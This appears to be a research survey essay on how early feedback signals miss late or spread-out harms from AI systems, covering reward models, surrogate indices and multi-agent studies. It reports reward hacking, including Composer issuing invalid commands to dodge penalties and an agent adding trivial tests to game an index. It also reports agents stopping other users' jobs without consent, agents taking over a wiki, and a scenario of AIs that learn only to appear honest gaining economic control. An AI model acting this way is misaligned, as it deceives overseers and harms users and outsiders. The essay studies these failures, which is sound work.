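Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which carries out longer tasks but still usually gets feedback within an hour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

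Cursor also found two kinds of reward hacking. One arose because Cursor at first threw out training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. With the numbers from the Tab example, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question earns 0. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it. Cursor saw through its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

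Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. That is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which annoy users straight away. User reports don't help with patch A, because the user has nothing to complain about until month six. Fixing only the hacks that people notice can also favour an agent whose misconduct takes longer to discover, as in Christiano's argument.

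Cursor's closest measure of later success is whether an edit stays in the code, but the company doesn't say how long the edit has to stay. Cursor expects agents to work for hours between messages from the user, which would make feedback less frequent but let users judge a finished result.

### A month of conversations

The strongest independent evidence about longer use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one chatbot. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

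In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Participants didn't find the warm versions more helpful overall, but became more attached to them. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

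Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate people's long-term approval of warm behaviour, but the warm versions were still ahead after 20 sessions. The online shoppers changed their ranking of two chatbots once they learned what they had bought. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a developer who waited a month for the engagement ratings would still have rewarded warmth, but less strongly. If the warm versions' lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions.

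The participants had to chat on a schedule, so the experiment can't show how often they would have returned by choice. Studies of ordinary use can observe this, but they make it harder to tell whether the use caused the outcomes. OpenAI found in research with MIT that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but stressed that this was only a correlation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Loneliness might lead people to use a companion more and also lower their well-being.

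### What each signal would reward

Even an unbiased measurement of later behavior can show too small a change to train on. *SERM* (2026) reports an A/B test of a new model for judging the relevance of search results. Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, but the share of users still active after 14 days rose by only 0.036%. If half of users normally return, that is a rise from 50% to 50.018%. A developer would need about 62 million users in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error, unless other data helped reduce the noise.

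A return visit is also weak evidence about any single reply, since a user may have had dozens of conversations in two weeks. Pinterest has therefore trained recommendations on what users do shortly after a recommendation. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a related measure, the number of successful sessions, rises and falls with retention. This is a correlation, like the link between hearts and retention at Meta.

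The table compares what a policy could learn from each signal.

| Signal | Useful behaviour it rewards | Other behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Clear, correct answers | Flattery |
| Heart | Kindness | Unnecessary goodbyes |
| Another message within ten minutes | Interesting conversation | Leaving a question half answered |
| Edit stays in the code | Working code | Avoiding difficult edits |
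| Return visit | Lasting usefulness | Dependence |
| Well-being survey after a month | Advice that improves people's lives | Influencing how people answer the survey |

A well-being survey looks like the best of these for a companion chatbot, but it has to include people who stopped using the product. Otherwise, a policy could raise the average by driving unhappy users away.

### The missing comparison

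Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that serious harm occurred alongside heavy use of a sycophantic product. Some of the conversations are strong reason for concern because the chatbot encouraged delusions or discouraged someone from seeking help. But the cases can't show how much more common crises became, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and some would have had a crisis anyway.

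After releasing GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate also lacks a comparison group of similar people who used another version or no chatbot, so nobody can tell how many of those cases the product caused.

HH provides even less evidence about late consequences. OpenAI released it to everyone and withdrew it within days, so there are no results after six weeks of use. Comparing users in April with users in June wouldn't replace those results, because the two groups would also differ in what they had read about ChatGPT and what they used it for.

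A company could instead run two versions for three months with randomly chosen users, then compare return visits, well-being and the results of decisions people made on the chatbot's advice. Doing this with a version already known to be harmful would be hard to justify. Kirk and colleagues had ethical approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring even for a much milder experiment.

Even then, the company would learn only which of two finished models had the better three-month score. Training on that score could produce behaviour that neither model had shown, just as training on hearts produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. To find out whether it does, the company would have to train one copy of a model on quick reactions and another on three-month results, then follow each copy's users for longer than three months.

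## When the costs fall on many other people

An evaluation can miss a harm because it is spread thinly over many people, even if all of it happens right away. Suppose 41 researchers share a computer cluster, and one researcher's agent splits its job into hundreds of small ones. The small jobs don't trigger a rule that delays large jobs, so the results arrive an hour earlier. But each small job has to load the same data again, which makes the other 40 researchers each wait three minutes longer. Together they lose two hours (40 × 3 minutes), so the action causes a net loss of one hour, though a judge who reads only the user's record would score it as a gain of one hour.

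Waiting six months wouldn't correct this score, because nobody reports a delay of three minutes. A colleague who suspected something couldn't confirm it from their own waits either. If daily waits vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the colleague would need about 800 days with the trick and 800 without it before the expected three-minute difference was twice its standard error.

The judge needs the cluster's log, with every job's owner, start time and wait. With all 40 people's waits, 20 days of each kind would be enough if the waits varied independently. It would take longer in practice, because people who share a queue have long waits on the same days. But someone has to measure the delay only once. After that, a judge can subtract the rough delay a small job causes from the agent's reward on the first afternoon.

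Often there is no shared log of the effects on other people. An agent might phone 40 shops to find its user the best price, taking three minutes of somebody's time at each. The developer would have to survey some of the shops to find out how the calls affected them.

An ordinary A/B test can make the trick look even more useful. Suppose 20 of the 41 researchers get an agent that uses the trick and 21 get one that doesn't. Each researcher with the trick gains 60 minutes a day but loses 3 to each of the 19 others who have it, and so ends up 3 minutes ahead. Each researcher without it loses 3 minutes to each of the 20 who have it, or 60 in total. The trick therefore appears to be worth 63 minutes a day, but if everyone gets it, each researcher gains 60 minutes, loses 120 and ends up 60 minutes worse off than before. To measure that loss, the developer has to give everyone on a cluster the same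 version and compare whole clusters, or switch versions for everyone from day to day.

*Aligned with Whom?*, by Korinek and Balwit, distinguishes the direct alignment problem, which is whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from the social alignment problem, which is how it affects larger groups or society. The agent on the cluster does well on the first problem but badly on the second.

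### The same choices with a different result

In the cluster example, a judge could at least add up everyone's gains and losses. In other cases, a group's result depends on how its members' choices combine. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that each send a request to A or B, or wait. A group finishes all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests go to A and at least two go to B. If one group sends nine requests to A and another sends five to A and four to B, neither finishes. If each group sends seven to A and two to B, both finish, although the total sent to A is still 14.

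In one test, the researchers gave every agent a number. All nine members of a group got the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, arranged differently across the 24 groups. The agents sent nearly the same total number of requests to A (160 of 216 in one condition and 158 in the other), but the mix of requests within groups in the second condition let nine groups finish all eight jobs. A judge who scored each agent's choice separately would have given the two conditions almost the same score.

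### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people who share something limited each have their own agent. They compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, in 77 scenarios across four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
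- Four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but the machines that test the changes can't handle all of them in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which can fit them in only by moving someone else's routine appointment.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order or a travel booking, and one of them has a particular request.

The agents in the teams below could message each other. The figures for the first two settings are percentages of the value of the best possible plan. At the clinic, an attempt counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

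| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons in different tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In the merging task, the teams rarely put the most valuable changes first.

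At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls, but in 80% of the cases of this kind that Opus 5's team missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents even did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5% on the episodes that both kinds of team ran).

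With group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. The agent had the request when it committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of cases.

Each of these causes has its own remedy. The clinic teams rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators, with clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. When the researchers reran failed group orders, allowing only a lead agent to check out helped no more than trying again (47.4% against 45.5% for Opus 5). Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the failures.

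The coordinator has a somewhat unfair advantage because it receives every user's request. In real life, the users may not know each other or want to share an agent. The scenarios also involve fairly large losses to people on a known list, so they are better evidence about competition for shared resources than about three-minute delays. Paliskara and colleagues didn't train any agents on these tasks, so the experiment can't show what agents would learn from being rewarded for serving individual users.

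### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Agents can also harm outsiders when they all share the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but missing a case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

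The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The researchers compared the choice a single agent made with the choice a team made. In the team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

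Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A coder who has finished one part may never run the whole program, or may notice that it misses patients but consider that another coder's job. A judge who scored each part against its instructions could give all eight coders full marks.

To test the idea, a language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had found that it harmed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the original difference.

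This analysis can't establish the cause on its own, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and observed the result.

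| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification and one coder in charge | 31.8 | 62% |

The coder in charge of safety could change any part of the program. Telling all eight coders they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The written specification worked differently from the other changes, in that it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test more.

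The explanation fits less well in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Combining a specification with a safety lead was still the most reliable remedy, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points short. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, and an independent ethics lead closed it.

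A developer who tests only single agents would therefore miss some of this harm and couldn't predict its size from the model's capability. Testing the assembled program on past patients would have revealed the missed cases within hours. Here the judge has to look at a larger piece of work rather than wait longer.

### A fair rule that harms a group later

Harm can be spread across many people and also appear late. Liu, Dean and colleagues gave an early formal demonstration of this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using rules meant to make automated decisions fair. One rule requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants from two groups. It is clear on the day of the decision whether the bank has complied, but Liu and colleagues asked what happens to the groups afterwards.

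Their model has one step. A person with credit score x repays a loan with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c₊, and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

and the change in the group's average score is the sum of π(x)τ(x)Δ(x) over all scores, where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. The group improves, stagnates or declines depending on whether this sum is positive, zero or negative.

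Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants a repayment chance of at least 80%. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance.

| Rule | Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score |
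|---|---|---|
| Bank maximises profit | 20 | +10.5 |
| Bank must approve 40% | 40 | +3.0 |
| Bank must approve 60% | 60 | −4.5 |

The 20 good loans raise scores by 52.5 points each on average, and every further loan lowers them by 37.5. With a required rate of 60%, the group gets three times as many loans and ends up with worse credit than if the bank had lent it nothing. A single borrower's default looks like bad luck, so the effect of the rule is visible only in the group's average.

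Such a rule can also help the group by getting loans to people the bank would otherwise turn down. If some people in the group had a 75% chance of repaying, loans would raise their scores by about 19 points on average, but a bank that required 80% would reject them. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules help in more cases when there is a natural form of measurement error. For example, a bank that underestimates how likely a group is to repay lends that group too little to begin with.

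The model assumes that someone knows how scores respond to loans. Later researchers relaxed this assumption and allowed other things to change. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes a model by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions affect how many customers from each group stay. A company could then report that its remaining customers from a group were satisfied even though most of that group had left.

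Another survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), describes methods that learn the delayed effect from data. They reweight the outcomes of earlier decisions to estimate the effect of a new policy, then use the estimate as a reward. This is the same standard correction for old data, and it works better here than for a coding agent because a loan is one decision rather than a chain of a hundred. It still can't estimate what happens to applicants whom the old policy never approved.

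*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) treats the later effect as a constraint instead of a reward. The developer defines one or more measures of delayed harm, g, each of which is zero or less when the policy's later effects are fair. Training then looks for the most accurate policy that keeps every g at or below zero. Extra accuracy therefore can't make up for harm to a group, as it could if the developer combined accuracy and harm in one score. But somebody must still choose the groups and decide when to measure the harm.

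### Who would pay for misaligned AI

A company has a strong reason to correct its agents if it pays for the damage they do. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* argues that people aided by AI systems with short-term goals could hold their own against AI systems with long-term plans. In the comments on the essay, Christiano described how penalties for tampering could favour agents that avoid only what people later catch. Researchers then disagreed about how often companies would pay for the damage their agents do.

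Ben Edelman, who co-wrote the essay, expected businesses to deal with the problem because it would harm them directly. He argued that climate change is hard to address because almost all the harm from burning fossil fuels falls on people other than those who burn them. He thought a misaligned AI system was more like a dishonest employee, who puts the employer at risk.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, expected the most important harms to fall on society. In his scenario, AI systems start committing something like accounting fraud, and developers find that a standard training method seems to stop it. Governments then require everyone to use that method. Visible failures decline, but some systems have only learned to appear honest, and they gradually take over more of the economy. Gao accepted that this scenario depends on the problem being easier to hide than to solve.

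Edelman agreed that Gao's argument would be convincing if nearly all the costs fell on others, but said he was very uncertain whether they would. He expected decision-makers to start listening once AI systems hurt people. Gao replied that climate change already affects millions of people and governments still move slowly.

The answer depends partly on the size of the harm. If an action earns a company $1 and does $2 of damage, the company loses money only if it bears more than half of the damage. If the damage is $100, it loses money if it bears just over 1%. Edelman's view is therefore most plausible for large harms that people can trace to the company, because lawsuits and lost customers return some of the cost to it. Small, scattered harms are closer to Gao's case.

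An organization can also bear the whole loss and still fail to correct it. If one university employs all 41 researchers on the cluster, it loses a net hour of their time whenever the agent uses its trick. Edelman's argument holds only if someone at the university notices the loss.

Some recent damage has affected outsiders first. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports from September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki that spring. The incident had not been disclosed until then, which fits Gao's view better than Edelman's. But it affected one identifiable website and the press eventually found out, so it is weak evidence about harms that nobody notices.

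### Scoring the whole group

Developers could reward agents for what happens to everyone affected. All the scenarios from *Worse Together* except the merging task are to become a public benchmark, MAMUBench, which scores outcomes for the group. Paliskara and colleagues also suggest research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

The simplest approach would give every agent the group's total score, but with sixteen agents, one that did nothing would get the same reward as the one that did the most useful work. It is better to simulate the situation with and without one agent's action and reward that agent by the difference in the total. For the trick on the cluster, that difference is correctly −1. This method doubles the amount of computation, which is already large. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios takes about 3.4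 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or 46 million per scenario.

Scoring agents on the total can also reward behaviour that the people affected would object to. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per attempt, while Opus 5 never did. Attempts with this interference usually had higher group scores than attempts at the same scenario without it, so training on the total could encourage agents to interfere. A developer could penalise interference without consent, or reward an even spread of results, but would then have to decide how much total value to give up in exchange.

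*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up in the process. On the cluster, the university can decide that one researcher's hour counts as much as another's and put that rule in the reward. The 40 shops have no such arrangement with the developer of the agent that phones them, so the developer would be deciding how much their time counts without asking them.

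## How well early evidence predicts late results

After a developer has decided whose losses count, it still has to predict the losses that come late. Statisticians do this with a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later result that matters more. Forecasters state a probability and later compare it with what happened. Both methods have long records outside AI, and researchers have begun to test them on AI systems.

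### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

A hospital might test a cancer drug by measuring tumours after three months instead of counting deaths over five years. This works if tumour size captures everything the drug does to survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a condition: once you know the early measure, knowing who received the treatment tells you nothing more about the late result. In symbols,

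W ⊥ Y | S, X,

where W is the treatment, Y the late result, S the early measure, X what was known beforehand, such as the patient's age, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

Speed fails this condition for the order system. Another patch could gain 10, as patch A does, but also delete the old files. A company that knew only the speed gain would still want to know which patch it had, because patch A has a 20% chance of filling the disk. The disk space that each order leaves occupied is a much better surrogate, because if two patches leave the same amount, the disk fills on the same day with either.

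### The surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They first proposed the method in 2019, and it needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment and the early measures, but ends before the late result. The second is a set of older records with the early measures and the late result, but no information about the treatment. From the older records, a researcher estimates

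μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average late result for people with early measures s and background x. This is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

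The prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, those who received the treatment don't differ systematically from those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together.
- Comparability: people with the same early measures and background have the same pattern of late results in both sets of data.

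Neither data set contains both the treatment and the late result, so researchers can't use them to test surrogacy, the assumption that the treatment affects the late result only through the early measures. For example, smaller classes might also make children more persistent, and test scores might not capture that.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four sites. They set aside Riverside's late results and the other three sites' records of who had received the training. An index based on the first 18 months of employment, earnings and welfare data gave an estimate close to the true long-term effect in Riverside. The estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year measurement, because the index leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later employment and earnings.

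This was a fairly easy test, because all four sites were in one state and took part in the same programme. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched late results across several studies of the same kind of treatment. A library for coding agents would need studies that followed agents' work for years, and the agents would have changed by the time those studies ended.

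### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors wanted to suppress them. During an extra beat, the heart contracts before it has filled, so it pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Drugs that prevented extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

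The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this directly. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and randomly assigned 755 to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of an abnormal heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9).

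*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs succeeded on the early measure, suppressing the extra heartbeats, but made the rhythm disturbances that did occur more lethal. A second trial, with a third drug, also ended early because of deaths.

Prentice's condition failed because the drugs affected survival in ways that the count of extra beats didn't reflect. Two patients with the same count could have very different chances of survival if only one was taking flecainide. An index fitted on untreated patients would not have shown this difference, however many patients were in the data.

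The early measure looked even better in a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients the researchers could still assess had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was an effective treatment for arrhythmia and noted that they hadn't designed the study to measure survival. Part of the problem is that researchers can't count arrhythmias in patients who have died, so the early measure left out the worst results.

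*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then sometimes applied the larger trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence, although the trial covered only people who had had heart attacks. The relationship between early and late results can differ from one group to another, whether the results are good or bad.

### An index fitted on human engineers

The heart drugs didn't set out to lower the count of extra beats, but training pushes an agent towards whatever raises its score. An invented example shows what this does to an index. A company has records of patches by two equally large groups of engineers:

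| Engineers | Patches with ten or more tests | Patches that fail within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% |
| Hurried | 10% | 11% |

In this example, the tests themselves don't prevent any failures. Careful engineers write more tests and also think about full disks, and 1% of their patches fail, compared with 11% of other engineers' patches. Careful engineers write nine in ten of the patches that have ten or more tests, so 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2% of those patches fail. Of the patches with fewer tests, 10% fail. The company uses the 2% and 10% figures as its index.

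It then has an agent whose patches fail 11% of the time and usually come with few tests. The index predicts a 10% failure rate, so it looks accurate. If the company counts each failure as a loss of 100 points, adding ten trivial tests raises the agent's score by 8 points a patch. The agent soon learns to do this in training, because it is much easier than preventing failures. The index now predicts a 2% failure rate, but 11% of the patches still fail.

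Checking the index on the agent's work before training would therefore have given the company false confidence. The company could refit the index on patches written after training, but it would have to wait a year for failures to appear. By then the agent might have started imitating some other feature of careful engineers' work, such as long comments.

An index is harder to exploit when it measures steps in the process that causes the harm. For example, an agent can lower the measured disk space that each order leaves occupied only by making the disk fill more slowly or by tampering with the measurement.

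### How often early and late results disagree

Large websites and apps have a lot of experience with this problem, because each may run more than 10,000 experiments a year and most last two weeks or less. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop at which 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), for instance, finds that in 200 tests at Netflix, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. It concludes, under what it considers reasonable assumptions, that testing more ideas quickly is worth the occasional mistake.

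The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people are shown, pricing, or squeezing more money out of players in games.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped marking down clickbait and other low-quality posts for some users | Activity higher on most measures after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube marked down tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
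| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent lower at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

Badges kept their sign and lost most of their size, which the experts consider more common than a reversal.

The 95% agreement at Netflix is encouraging for a developer choosing between two finished products, but it's a poor estimate of how often an early measure will correctly predict the late results of behaviour trained on that measure. Most of the experiments tested changes that people had designed for various reasons, while an agent trained on clicks will keep finding changes like the first one in the table. There is also less evidence about harmful changes, because platforms usually stop an experiment that is obviously going badly and never learn its late result.

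One participant gave an example of what happens when people optimize for the surrogate. Suppose past experiments show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60, because the notification produces visits without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

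Hidden common causes create a similar error even when nobody is gaming the measure. For example, liking a chatbot may explain both hearts and return visits. An index fitted on ordinary records would then treat some of the later loyalty as an effect of the early activity. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can make an index overestimate late effects, and that engagement can even rise while retention falls. Some estimates from such methods had the wrong sign when researchers compared them with a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora.

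*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Researchers optimised a policy for choosing which customers to target against an index, and the late result was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing one. This suggests that an index can be a much better target than a raw early measure. However, a policy that only picks customers has few ways to game an index, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that the paper's comparison with a policy trained on true late results had little statistical power.

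The workshop's experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking an index.

### Calibrating a judge on a sample

A language-model judge's score can also serve as the early measure. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply the idea of the surrogate index to such scores, in four steps:

1. A cheap judge scores every answer.
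2. A better and more expensive source, the oracle, labels a small sample.
3. The developer fits a curve f that converts the judge's scores into expected oracle labels. It can take the length of the answer into account, since judges often favour long ones.
4. For each new policy, the oracle labels some of its answers, and the developer checks whether f is still right on average.

The last step works because the error in a policy's estimated value is exactly the average of Y − f(S, X) over that policy's answers, where Y is the oracle's label, S is the judge's score and f(S, X) is the curve's prediction. Suppose the curve predicts an average of 0.80 for a new policy's answers but the oracle's labels average 0.70. The curve then overestimates that policy's value by 0.10, and the developer should refit it or stop quoting its numbers.

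Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With oracle labels for 5% of the data, it ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its average accuracy in ranking pairs was 94% across all the sample sizes they tried.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but intervals calculated from the uncalibrated scores contained it in none of 50 runs. With calibration, they contained it about 95% of the time. One of the five policies was deliberately unhelpful. The curve fitted on the ordinary policy overrated it by 0.31, and the fourth step detected this error.

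The same experiment tested reweighting old data, the standard correction for a policy that has changed. This method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as chance, even after the researchers stabilised the weights. The old policy had rarely produced the kinds of answers that the new policies tended to produce.

The oracle in these tests was GPT-5, so the results show that a small sample can make a cheap judge agree with a better one, but not that either judge can predict late results. Landesberg and Narayan intend the oracle to be something like expert ratings or business results. The method would work the same way with those, but each new policy would need fresh labels, which would take as long to arrive as the results themselves.

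The check on averages can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent chooses patches A and B equally often, and the curve gives A a value of 8 when its true value is −10, and B a value of −11 when its true value is 7. The average error is zero, but the curve ranks the worse patch higher. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separately within bands of scores, which would expose these errors.

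### Forecasts of world events

A judge could also be a good forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

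Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots also lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a developer would need to choose its forecaster carefully. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, although it compares the models with people's forecasts from 2024 and has to adjust for the different questions.

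Some ForecastBench entries include models trained specially for forecasting. Events that have already resolved provide a natural reward for such training. If the model gives a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty can be (p − y)². When the true chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p equals q. A model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate, and persuading anyone gains it nothing.

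Suppose the true risk of a full disk is 20%, and one judge always estimates 2% while another always estimates 20%. Their average penalties, measured by squared error, are 0.192 and 0.160. After about 80 resolved cases, the expected difference is twice its standard error. Rarer risks need far more cases, about 2,000 to distinguish a correct estimate of 1% from a mistaken 0.1% by the same standard.

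These records cover short periods. Metaculus scored the bots in spring 2026 on 297 questions, all of which resolved between January and May. A forecaster who does well three months ahead may do much worse two years ahead, and testing this in a tournament would take years. A developer can get results sooner by testing a model on past events, for instance by asking it about 2025 while showing it only documents from before 2023. But a recent model's pretraining data may include the answer, and a model trained only on data from before 2025 will be less capable.

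The questions also concern public events, which many people write about, whereas hardly anyone has written about a particular company's disk. Predictions of when merged code would change were only slightly better than guessing.

### Forecasts about an agent's own work

Research agents make a more relevant kind of forecast whenever they choose an experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose. In eight AI research tasks, the model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The study compared each model with the best human expert on each task. At least two experts attempted each task, and 24 took part in total. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score the expert reaches in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

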